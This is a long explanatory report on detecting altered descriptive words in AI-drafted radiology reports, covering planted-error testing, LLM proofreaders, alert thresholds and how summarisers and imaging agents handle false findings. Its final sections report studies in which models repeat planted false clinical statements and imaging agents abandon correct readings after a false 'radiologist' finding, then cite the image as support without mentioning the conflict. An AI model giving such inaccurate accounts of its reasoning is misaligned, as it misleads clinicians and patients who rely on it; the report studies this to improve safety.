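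Both calculations assume that the results are independent, but results from the same radiologist tend to be similar. A radiologist who never opens the earlier scan, for example, may miss every altered "stable". To correct for this, the tester divides the number of alterations by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number per reader and *r* is the correlation between results from the same reader. With six readers, ten alterations each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 60 alterations count as about 32 independent ones. The interval around 75% widens to between 58% and 87%, and a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 9%.

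Giving the same six people more alterations helps less and less. If the correlation between results from the same reader is 0.1, even thousands of alterations would count as fewer than 60 independent ones. The department would need 57 readers, with ten alterations each, to reach the equivalent of 300 independent alterations. Most departments therefore can't show on their own that their miss rate is below 1%, so several hospitals would have to combine their results.

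The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the airport data suggest it could be lower. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. An officer's score needed about 100 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers rather than chance. By the researchers' formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.02 between any two results from the same officer. At that value, the 60 alterations would count as about 50 independent ones.

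By the same formula, a short test is too unreliable for a department to use to rank its radiologists. Ten alterations each would give a reliability of about 0.2 at the airport's correlation, and only about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.1. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted threats per officer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* had also advised combining enough data before judging anyone.

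If the detection rate rises from 75% to 85% between two rounds, for example after a change to the editing screen, a department needs about 250 independent alterations in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 60 per round, it could easily miss it.

### Why false alarms count too

The tester has to count false alarms as well as detections, because a radiologist who queried every descriptor would catch every alteration but make the drafts useless. Suppose a department runs its test with 60 altered and 540 unaltered drafts, warns its radiologists to be more careful, and repeats the test with new cases. The table gives illustrative results, and its last three rows apply them to 10,000 ordinary drafts, 1% of which contain an error.

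| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations caught | 45 of 60 (75%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Unaltered drafts wrongly flagged | 11 of 540 (2.0%) | 40 of 540 (7.4%) |
| Errors caught in 10,000 drafts | 75 | 90 |
| False alarms in 10,000 drafts | 202 | 733 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 11% |

After the warning, the radiologists catch more errors, but they also raise about 35 extra false alarms for each extra error they catch. They are no better at telling wrong words from right ones. The usual measure of that ability, *d*′, is about 2.7 in both rounds. It is found by converting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. The warning has only lowered the radiologists' threshold for flagging a word, whereas rarity raises it. The department may still prefer the second round's result for wrong-side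 errors before surgery, because a false alarm takes only a minute to check and a miss could lead to the loss of a kidney.

The same calculation, applied to the mammography rates published by Evans and colleagues, gives a *d*′ of about 1.4 in routine work and 1.8 in the test session. Their radiologists may therefore have been slightly worse at recognising cancer in routine work, as well as more reluctant to report it. With only 50 cancers, though, this difference could be due to chance.

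The count of false alarms in edited drafts should exclude changes of style, because radiologists rewrite a great deal that isn't wrong. Changing a correct "right" to "left" counts as a false alarm, and it is worse than an unnecessary query because it adds an error to the report. An unaltered draft may also contain an error the AI made itself, and a reader who corrects it should get credit. The two radiologists who confirmed the alterations should therefore check every changed descriptor in the unaltered drafts against the images.

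Airports haven't solved the problem of measuring false alarms. The software in Buser and colleagues' study recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that officers rejected. Many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Obvious errors, warned readers and pooled results

Planted errors can be easier to notice than real ones because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport officers rate 600 bag images with planted threats. Based on their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. The researchers warn that officers could learn to look for signs of fakery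 instead of for threats.

An altered draft can have similar flaws, such as a double space where the old word was or a measurement in a format the drafting system never uses. A department can check for them by giving colleagues a mix of altered and unaltered drafts, without the images, and asking which ones are altered. If the alterations are supposed to leave no contradiction in the text, the colleagues should do no better than chance.

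The planted errors also have to be new in each round. At the European airport, the average detection rate for planted threats rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. High scores made it harder to tell good officers from weaker ones, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

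Even a well-run programme may overstate detection. When testers took real prohibited items through the same airport's checkpoints, officers found 79% of them, a lower rate than for planted images. Officers who did well on the planted images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores were useful for comparing officers but not for estimating how many real items they would find. A department can check for a similar gap by having two radiologists compare a sample of signed reports with the images and count the AI system's own errors that remain.

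Asking radiologists for consent warns them that a test is coming. Evans and colleagues limited this problem by showing each radiologist only about eight inserted cases. A department could ask for consent to a year of occasional planted errors without saying when they will begin. It should also compare results from early and late in the test. If detection jumps after someone discovers the first planted error, radiologists have probably told each other about it, and the later results show how they read when they expect a test.

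An overall detection rate can obscure poor detection of the errors that matter most. In the airport's tests with real items, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun, after the researchers adjusted for test difficulty and other factors. Detection may vary just as much between types of descriptor. For example, the 45 alterations caught out of 60 could consist of 14 of 15 wrong sides, 14 of 15 reversed findings, 10 of 15 wrong severities and 7 of 15 wrong statements about change over time. The radiologists would then have caught 93% of the wrong sides but only 47% of the errors about change.

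The mix of alterations can also distort the overall rate. If the tester had planted 48 wrong sides and reversed findings and only 6 alterations of each other kind, the same radiologists would have scored about 86% instead of 75%. The rates for each kind are imprecise. Radiologists noticed 7 of 15 altered statements about change, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 25% to 70%. Even at 70%, they would miss three in ten, so the department should test more of these alterations before it relies on its radiologists to notice a wrong "stable".

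## Checking report wording by software

Radiologists who rarely see an altered descriptive word may become less willing to question one, but a program applies the same settings however rare the errors are. It can also check every report before the radiologist signs it. Whether the program would catch "stable" used wrongly depends mainly on what it can compare the word with.

### What each kind of check can see

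The simplest checkers apply fixed rules. In the thyroid example, a rule could add up the points and raise an alert if the total doesn't match the reported level. Other rules could compare the side in the report with the side on the order, or flag a nodule measured in metres. A department can see why a rule raised an alert, but a rule covers only what its author foresaw. The software also has to identify which finding each word describes, because a chest report can correctly mention a nodule on the right and an old rib fracture on the left.

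An LLM proofreader checks the whole report for inconsistent statements. *RadCoT* instructs an LLM to do this in six steps. The model checks anatomy and sides, then measurements, then whether the sections agree with each other. It compares the findings with the impression, including qualifiers such as "possible", and finishes by looking for missing content and non-standard terms. A model working this way can flag "enlarging" as inconsistent with "6 mm, previously 6 mm" without a rule for that pair.

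The third kind of checker compares the text with the scan. It is the only kind that could catch a wrong word consistent with the rest of the report and the patient's records. The table shows what each kind could catch in principle.

| Alteration | Fixed rules | LLM proofreader | Image-text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" to "left" in the impression only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Right" to "left" throughout | Only if another record names the side | Only if another record names the side | Yes |
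| "Taller than wide" to "wider than tall", old score kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same change, with the score and advice altered to match | No | No | Yes |
| "Stable" to "enlarging" beside two equal measurements | Yes, if the software can extract both | Yes | Yes |
| "Stable" to "enlarging" with no measurements | No | No | Only with the earlier scan |
| "Possible" to "definite" throughout | No | No | Seldom |

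Access to more records would fill some of the gaps. Yifan Peng, who helped develop one of the proofreaders described below, says in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* that the long-term goal is to also check reports against earlier studies and laboratory results.

### How LLM proofreaders do on planted errors

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues report the least encouraging results. A radiologist and a resident wrote four altered versions of each of 256 reports, with one error in each version. Two other radiologists confirmed that the errors were plausible and could affect care. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports. Llama 3.3 70B, which hospitals can run on their own computers, flagged 54.0%. The table gives GPT-4.1's detection rates.

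| Planted error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location, such as "left" for "right" frontal lobe | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Contradiction, such as "progressive" for "stable" | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Impossible finding, such as "metal calcifications" | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

The first two rows matter most because a radiologist would probably notice "metal calcifications" anyway. GPT-4.1 missed about half of the wrong locations in MRI reports, any of which could direct a surgeon to the wrong site. The researchers suggest that CT reports may use more standardised anatomical terms, which would make errors easier for a model to detect.

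These rates may be lower than a well-configured checker would achieve. The researchers gave both models a plain instruction with no examples or tuning, and newer models were available by the time the study appeared. Every report in the test contained an error, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Without unaltered reports, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 was poor at recognising wrong locations or just had a high threshold for flagging them.

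Tuning a model for the task can change both its detection rate and its false alarms. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, trained Llama 3 70B further on about 1,800 chest X-ray reports, half of them containing errors GPT-4 had inserted. Before this training, the model found 89% of left-right errors in the test reports, but nearly half of its left-right flags were wrong. Afterwards it found only 72%, but 83% of those flags were right. BiomedBERT, a much smaller tuned model, balanced detection and false alarms better than either version on left-right errors, finding 80% of them with 89% of its flags right, but it found only 30% of "interval change" errors, compared with 64% for the tuned Llama.

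Even the 64% is weak evidence about a wrong "stable", because Sun and colleagues used "interval change" loosely. One of their examples is a pneumonia that affects one lung in the findings and both in the impression. Two experts also examined 14 reports that were supposed to contain such an error, and they agreed that GPT-4 had inserted it correctly in only eight.

### How they do on errors from real work

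*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had made and later corrected. The instructions listed the types of error, gave examples and told the models to work sentence by sentence. In the main test of 1,431 errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 89% and GPT-4 found 65%. In a second test, the models and eight people read the same 200 reports, of which 100 contained a total of 120 errors and 100 had none.

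| Reader | Errors found | Error-free reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Physicians outside radiology | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

Physicians outside radiology are the closest match to referring clinicians. They missed a third of the errors even though finding errors was their task, and they queried about one correct report in eight. Each group had only two readers, so the differences between radiologists and the models could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 found 28 of 29 wrong locations but only 10 of 19 additions, such as unsupported statements. The best radiologist on additions found 17.

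DeepSeek-R1's rates are probably too high, because the researchers used LLMs including DeepSeek-R1 to help find the errors. A senior radiologist made the final decision, but an error that both the model and the junior annotator missed may not have been counted. The researchers also kept only 1,363 of the 4,480 corrected reports, excluding controversial reports, revised diagnoses and errors that had to be checked against the image. A text proofreader could therefore have caught only the kinds of error found in the remaining 30%.

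Wang and colleagues reported much better results on the 95,582 reports described earlier, 4.6% of which contained an error. Qwen3, an LLM from Alibaba, flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were right, which means it wrongly flagged roughly 490 of the 91,151 error-free reports, or about 0.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on reports with errors and on error-free reports, was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at a second.

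Qwen3 did better on wrong sides, typing slips and misnumbered lines than on contradictions between findings and impression, where a quarter of its flags were wrong. Obvious slips may therefore account for much of the 99%. It is also surprising that Qwen3 matched the final answers so closely, because the two senior radiologists who set them had at first shown only 79% agreement on which reports contained errors. This could happen if each had overlooked errors that the other saw, but another department should reproduce the result before relying on it.

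The researchers also compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 reports containing 335 errors. Qwen3 correctly categorized 320 errors, and the radiologists correctly categorized 223, 178 and 152. The comparison exaggerates Qwen3's advantage at finding errors, because a radiologist who found an error but chose the wrong category got no credit.

Wang and colleagues tried five models on 10,000 reports. Qwen3 did best, with an accuracy of 0.96, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But accuracy is a poor way to choose a checker, because about 95% of the reports had no error and a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.95.

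*RadCoT* also used real errors, 1,170 in 900 reports, and included 300 error-free reports for comparison. With a plain instruction, seven LLMs found 75% of the errors on average, and 80% of their flags were right. The six steps raised these figures to 83% and 88%. A detection counted only if the model placed the error in or next to the right sentence and named its category, which is stricter than only requiring it to flag the report. GPT-4o did best, finding 92% of the errors.

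### Combining rules with a language model

*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that a hospital in Wuhan uses routinely. It combines a small language model with a database of valid and invalid relationships between words. The language model might detect that "left lung business" should be "left upper lobe" (the two sound alike in Chinese), while the database can flag a mention of a prostate in a woman's report. When the radiologist submits a report with a suspected error, an alert window opens.

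In a test on 1,000 reports with 506 errors, the system found 86.4% of the errors but only 27 of the 35 side errors (77.1%). It wrongly flagged 58 reports, about 12% of the error-free ones. The share of all reports containing an error fell from 4.19% in the year before the system was introduced to 0.85% in the 16 months after. Side errors fell from 0.06% to 0.02%.

The fall is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it is real. Nobody reviewed all 1.4 million reports by hand, so errors that the system can't recognise may be missing from both rates. Pan and colleagues say they selected the 1,000 test reports at random from the earlier period, yet these contained about 12 times as many errors as expected from the 4.19% rate. The study also had no comparison group. Some radiologists told the researchers that the alerts had made them more careful, which would be a benefit separate from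 catching errors.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules with and without an additional LLM check. Six AI agents, which are LLMs that can use software tools and write into records, prepared documents such as follow-up entries and drafts for cancer meetings, all for invented patients. Without content checks, 19.4% of the runs led to at least one serious error, such as the wrong side for a finding that needed treatment. With fixed rules, the rate was 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding an LLM that checked certainty, negation and whether a finding was new reduced the rate to 13.2%.

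Together, the two checks prevented about a third of the serious errors, but they also blocked a lot of correct work. Only 71 of the 196 blocks by rules alone were justified (36%), as were 191 of the 595 blocks with both checks (32%). Half of the unnecessary blocks by rules alone came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the researchers hadn't defined a check for. A department that writes its own rules should check whether one rule causes a large share of the unnecessary blocks before it gives up on them.

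The researchers replaced the small checker with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026), for two of the agents, but this didn't solve the problem. The stronger model blocked about half as many actions as the small checker. Only 28% of its blocks were justified, and serious errors did not fall further. The agents were writing structured entries from several documents, so these percentages don't apply directly to finished radiology reports. Nobody appears to have published a test of the latest models on altered descriptors in such reports.

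### Comparing the text with the image

Research on checking reports against images has concentrated on chest X-rays. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) changed findings and their locations in correct reports to produce true and false descriptions, each paired with its X-ray. They then trained a model to classify whether a finding was real and whether its stated location was correct. Such a model could in principle detect that a nodule is on the right even if the report consistently places it on the left.

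When Mahmood and colleagues applied the model to AI-written reports, its results agreed almost perfectly with those from checking the same reports against correct ones. The concordance coefficient was 0.997, where 1 means identical scores. But the coefficient doesn't show how many wrong sides the model would detect in a department, or how many correct ones it would flag.

An image-text model may also ignore the image. According to *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), the test collections CorBenchX and ReXErr contain errors made by editing existing reports. If an edit leaves an odd phrase or a contradiction, a model can find the error from the text alone and still appear to use the X-ray. A department can test for this by giving the checker a correct report with another patient's scan. If the scan plainly doesn't match the report and the checker raises no alert, it isn't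 using the image properly.

An image-text model needs the earlier scan as well as the current one to check the word "stable". If the department's drafting system and checker use the same image model, the checker may repeat the mistake that put the wrong word in the draft.

### Why most alerts are false when errors are rare

Suppose a department checks 10,000 reports, of which 1% have an altered descriptor. A checker with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 80 of the 100 altered reports and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 14% of its 575 alerts are real. If 0.1% of the reports are altered, the checker catches eight of the ten and raises about 500 false alarms, so under 2% of its alerts are real.

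In general, if *p* is the share of reports with an error, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, lowering *f* increases the share of alerts that are real far more than raising *s* does. In the first example, a perfect detection rate would raise that share only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

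Published results are hard to compare because some researchers report false alarms as a share of error-free reports and others as a share of all flags.

| Checker | Errors in the test | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues) | Planted in every report | 66.5% | Not measured |
| Tuned Llama 3 (Sun and colleagues) | Planted in half of the reports | 64% to 76%, by type | 9% to 17% of flags |
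| RadCoT, average of seven models (*RadCoT*) | Real, in 75% of the reports | 83% | 12% of flags |
| DeepSeek-R1, second test (Zhou and colleagues) | Real, in half of the reports | 83% | 3% of error-free reports |
| RadCLARE (Pan and colleagues) | Real, 506 in 1,000 reports | 86% | About 12% of error-free reports |
| Qwen3 (Wang and colleagues) | Real, in 4.6% of the reports | 99% | 10% of flags, about 0.5% of error-free reports |

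A low share of wrong flags is easy to achieve when half or more of the test reports have errors, but the share will rise in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. *RadCoT* includes a calculation that assumes a 75% detection rate and a 9% false-alarm rate. On those assumptions, 68% of flagged reports would contain an error if 20% of all reports did, but only 14.5% if 2% did. At the 2% rate, a department would have to review 103 flagged reports out of every 1,000 reports to find 15 with an error.

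Altered descriptors that matter are even rarer. Left-right errors occurred at a rate of 0.06% in Wuhan before the checker was introduced. At that rate, a check with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would be right in about one in a hundred alerts. A useful check would need a much lower false-alarm rate, which a rule that compares the side in the report with the side in the order may have.

Requiring two checkers to agree can reduce false alarms. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4 and their tuned Llama on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports and kept the 606 in which both models found the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. About half or more of the reviewed alerts were real, a much higher share than in the examples above. But requiring agreement also discards errors that only one model finds, and nobody reviewed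 the unflagged reports to count the errors missed.

Software can also check reports in stages. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) compares three ways of doing this and gives an example of a false alarm that the first raised and the other two avoided. The radiology report correctly mentioned two earlier scans, and the model flagged their different dates as a contradiction.

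### What gets past both the reader and the software

Suppose readers miss 30% of alterations and software misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the software catches 80% of what the readers miss, and 6% of alterations (0.3 × 0.2) go undetected. If the software catches only half of what the readers miss, 15% go undetected.

If readers catch 70 of 100 alterations, software that catches 65 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 they miss has an overall detection rate of 80%. However, 65 of its 80 detections duplicate the readers' own. Other software could have the same overall rate but catch more of the alterations that readers miss, and testing the software alone would not show this difference. A department therefore needs to know the software's detection rate on the alterations that its own readers miss.

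Software and radiologists are likely to miss the same errors when both rely on the same clues. When the findings and the impression name the same wrong side, as in some of the Massachusetts errors, neither proofreading software nor a radiologist who rereads the draft without checking the scan can detect a contradiction. A radiologist who checks the scan can catch these errors, so text-only software is most useful alongside someone who uses the images.

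The Wenzhou results suggest that people and software also have different weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 found 25 of 27 wrong or misused words (93%), while the senior radiologists found 74% on average. But the junior radiologists found an average of 84% of additions, compared with the model's 53%. The radiologists and the model therefore probably didn't miss all the same errors, though these averages don't show how often they missed the same one.

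Readers may also behave differently once the software is in place. If they rely on it and begin to miss 50% of alterations, 10% will get past both reader and software, compared with 6% if their reading does not change, even if the two miss alterations independently. *RadCoT* warns of this reliance, and also that repeated false alarms can lead radiologists to ignore real ones.

The planted-alteration test from the previous section can measure the overlap. The tester runs the checker on the same altered drafts and counts the alterations that both the checker and the radiologist missed. If radiologists miss 15 of 60 alterations and the checker catches eight of those 15, the true share of missed alterations it would catch could be from about 30% to 75%, so a department will need to run several rounds or pool results with a partner hospital. The department should also repeat the test after radiologists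 have used the checker for a few months.

### Setting the alert threshold and reviewing the alerts

Many checkers can score each suspected error, and the department sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. The table shows three illustrative settings for 10,000 reports, 1% of which are altered.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
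| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 22 false alarms for each extra error caught, and moving from middle to loose adds 99. If the department considers one missed error as bad as 50 wasted checks, the middle setting is the best choice. Staff also need time to review the alerts. At 200 scans a day, the middle setting produces about 12 alerts a day and the loose one about 42.

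The threshold can differ between descriptors, because catching a wrong side before an operation justifies many more false alarms than catching a wrong severity word in a minor finding. Wang and colleagues suggest immediate alerts for confident detections of factual errors, such as wrong sides and units, and softer prompts for possible contradictions or omissions. To choose the settings, a department can run the checker silently on ordinary reports for a few weeks to learn how many alerts each threshold would produce.

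The reporting radiologist is the best person to review an alert, ideally before signing, because the scan is still open and a left-right error takes seconds to confirm. Zhou and colleagues propose that the LLM check the finished report in the background, highlight any suspected error and suggest a correction, which the radiologist accepts, changes or rejects before signing. They rule out automatic correction. A reviewer judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections to be right, so about one in 20 would have put a wrong or unsuitable phrase into the report if applied automatically.

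Only fast checkers are practical to run before the radiologist signs the report. Qwen3 took 5.8 seconds per report in Wang and colleagues' comparison. DeepSeek-R1 took about 49 seconds in the main Wenzhou test, and the researchers consider it better suited to checks that don't hold up the radiologist. If such a check finds an error after the report has gone out, the department has to issue an addendum and contact the referring clinician, who may already have acted on the report.

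A radiologist who has just approved a word may also dismiss an alert about it. For the few descriptors that could lead to an irreversible operation, the department could send dismissed alerts to a second radiologist. It shouldn't send unreviewed alerts to the referring clinician, who usually can't check them against the scan and would mostly be following up false alarms.

The department should record what happens to each alert and have radiologists compare a random sample of the reports that the software passed with the images. Reviewing only the alerts shows how many are correct but not how many errors the software missed. The department should also repeat the planted-alteration test whenever the model changes, which may happen without notice. Eminovic and colleagues could not keep one commercial model at a fixed version in their study because the supplier may update it under the same name.

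## When another AI system reads the altered report

Proofreading programs look for errors, but most software that reads signed reports is used for other tasks, such as explaining the report to the patient or preparing a case for a cancer meeting, and it normally treats the report as fact. If "mild" has become "severe", what the next person sees depends on how the software handles that word.

### What can happen to a wrong word

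Suppose a report should read "mild narrowing of the left carotid artery (30%)", but "mild" has become "severe", and an LLM then summarises the report. The table gives four hypothetical results.

| What happens to "severe" | Summary | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | "The left carotid artery is severely narrowed." | A clear but false statement, which may lead to a referral for surgery |
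| Dropped | "The left carotid artery is narrowed." | No severity, so the reader has to open the report or guess |
| Smoothed into vaguer words | "There is noticeable narrowing in a neck artery." | A phrase that could describe either mild or severe narrowing |
| Flagged as inconsistent | "The narrowing is listed as severe, but the figure given is 30%. Please check." | A question that a radiologist can settle from the scan |

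If the system drops or softens the incorrect "severe", this patient may avoid a needless referral, but only by luck. The system will probably do the same to a correct "severe", and then the summary for a patient who needs surgery won't mention how bad the narrowing is.

Repetition makes the error harder to correct. Once the wrong word is in the summary, the referral letter and the notes for a meeting, a clinician may think that three documents agree when all three come from one report. An addendum corrects the report, but the copies stay wrong until someone finds and corrects them.

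LLMs do repeat false statements from clinical text. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. One of these recommendations told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) adds that mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. A wrong descriptor is harder to recognise than a false recommendation. A model can check a recommendation against general medical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't show whether a particular patient's artery is mildly or severely narrowed.

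### How patient summaries handle altered reports

The largest test of this problem is a Stanford University study, *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered the impressions of 13,801 CT and MRI reports and examined how LLMs summarised a sample of them for patients.

The researchers sorted the terms they changed into eight categories: pathology, descriptors, anatomy, location, findings, confidence, study type and measurements. They took replacements for the first seven from a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked, and a program changed the numbers in the measurements. Their "descriptors" category covers words such as "mild" and "substantial". Elsewhere in this report, "descriptor" also covers certainty, location and size.

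They then drew 300 reports, 100 from each of three collections. Each report had five altered versions, three with replaced terms (one, up to four or up to 16) and two with parts of the impression removed. Six LLMs summarised the original and altered versions under two different instructions, which gave 18,000 pairs of summaries (300 × 5 × 6 × 2). GPT-5, as the judge, listed the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding, then scored whether the summary reflected the changes, kept the unaltered facts, kept the stated certainty and added anything new.

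GPT-5-mini scored best overall, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. The table shows how often each model's summary failed to reflect a replaced term.

| Category | Terms in the dictionary | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 47 | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Confidence | 9 | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors | 63 | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Pathology | 57 | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Both models carried over disease names much more reliably than the words that qualify them. Changes involving "suspicious" were especially likely to be lost. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 24 of 46 such changes.

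These percentages measure faithfulness to the altered report, so a low miss rate doesn't mean the patient is safe. A perfectly faithful summariser would pass on every error. In one of the researchers' examples, "mild gallbladder wall thickening" became "severe" and "no evidence of" inflammation became "cannot exclude". The patient's summary repeated both changes and received full marks. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini passed on nearly four in five of the altered descriptors.

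In another example, the alteration changed "mild" enlargement of lymph nodes near the right lung to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which kept the false "marked" from the patient. This isn't reassuring, because the same wording would also have hidden a real marked enlargement.

Summaries can also introduce new errors. When GPT-5-mini summarized reports with replaced terms, only about 85% of its summaries preserved all the unaltered facts, and 28% to 30% contained something that was in none of the source texts. Of 100 such additions that the researchers classified by hand, 45 were unsupported follow-up recommendations, 12 were added expressions of certainty, 9 were invented descriptors and 6 were invented locations. A hospital's summaries can therefore contain altered descriptors even when every report is correct.

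The instructions given to the model may encourage smoothing. The longer of the two versions told it to avoid unnecessarily alarming language and to be reassuring where appropriate. Across the six models, this version slightly lowered the odds that a summary reflected the replaced terms (odds ratio 0.84), though GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both. The researchers did not test which line was responsible.

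The reliability of these numbers depends partly on GPT-5's scoring. Two radiology residents scored 105 cases using the same rules, and the researchers compared their scores with GPT-5's using macro-F1, which measures agreement separately for each possible score and averages the results. Rare scores therefore count as much as common ones, and a value of 1 means complete agreement. GPT-5's macro-F1 was 0.55 with one resident and 0.56 with the other, while the residents' agreement with each other was 0.53. GPT-5 was therefore about as consistent with the residents as they were with each other, but their own agreement was modest. The residents agreed least on whether a summary contained an invented statement (0.46), so the rates of added content are the least certain.

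The miss rates may also be too high, because a program counted a miss whenever the replaced term didn't appear in GPT-5's list of changes, and it could have counted some correct paraphrases as misses. The rates also come mostly from reports with several changes. Versions with a single replaced term accounted for at most 600 of the 4,244 replacements behind GPT-5-mini's figures in the table, so the rates may not hold for a report with one wrong word. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may keep more of the qualifying words, which would improve their summaries of correct reports but make those of altered reports more misleading.

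The scores did not measure whether the models flagged the altered wording, and the models had little chance to do so. They received only the impression, so they could not detect that it contradicted the findings.

### How imaging agents respond to a false finding

Unlike a summariser that receives only text, an AI imaging agent can also look at the scan, so it could in principle detect that the report is wrong. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested whether agents keep a correct reading of an image when a false finding contradicts it.

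The pilot audit, run in August 2026, used 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images and four models from Anthropic's Claude family. Each agent first answered from the image alone, then answered again with access to a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to call. In another, it was a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted how often agents that were right at first gave up the correct answer.

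| Model | Correct first answers | Gave up after the tool's false finding | Gave up after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

The newer models resisted the tool fairly well but gave way to the supposed radiologist almost as often as the older models did. No agent gave up an answer because of the tool and then kept that answer when the radiologist disagreed. Roy and colleagues had expected the source to make no difference, because an earlier experiment found that wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

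The comparison doesn't prove that the word "radiologist" caused the difference. The agent saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool, which returned structured data, whereas it always saw the radiologist's finding, which was written in ordinary prose. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in those. In the other eight, it abandoned three correct answers (38%). To separate the effect of the source from that of the format, researchers would have to test a prose finding attributed to a machine and a radiologist's finding returned by a tool.

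Claude Opus 5's resistance to the tool may not have come from careful checking. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's result was right or wrong. This suggests that it mostly ignored the tool, in which case it would also gain little from correct results.

With only 13 to 18 usable cases per model, the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers stopped far short of the 251 cases they had planned to test, and they used one vendor's models and one collection of questions. Because they reversed whole findings, the audit doesn't show how an agent would respond to a slightly wrong size or severity. But a signed report normally reaches an agent as a radiologist's prose, the form in which the false findings did the most damage. A hospital that tests an agent only with faulty tools could therefore badly overestimate how well the agent resists a faulty report.

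The agents almost never mentioned a conflict in their explanations. Another LLM checked the answers that had changed from right to wrong and found a conflict mentioned in 2 of 13 explanations for one combination of model and condition, and in none for the other ten combinations. In most of the explanations, the agents cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described a normal dome-shaped diaphragm and no sign of over-inflated lungs. After the false claim, it described over-inflated lungs and the loss of the dome shape, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A clinician who saw only the second explanation would think that the agent had independently confirmed the finding.

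### Linking each statement to its source

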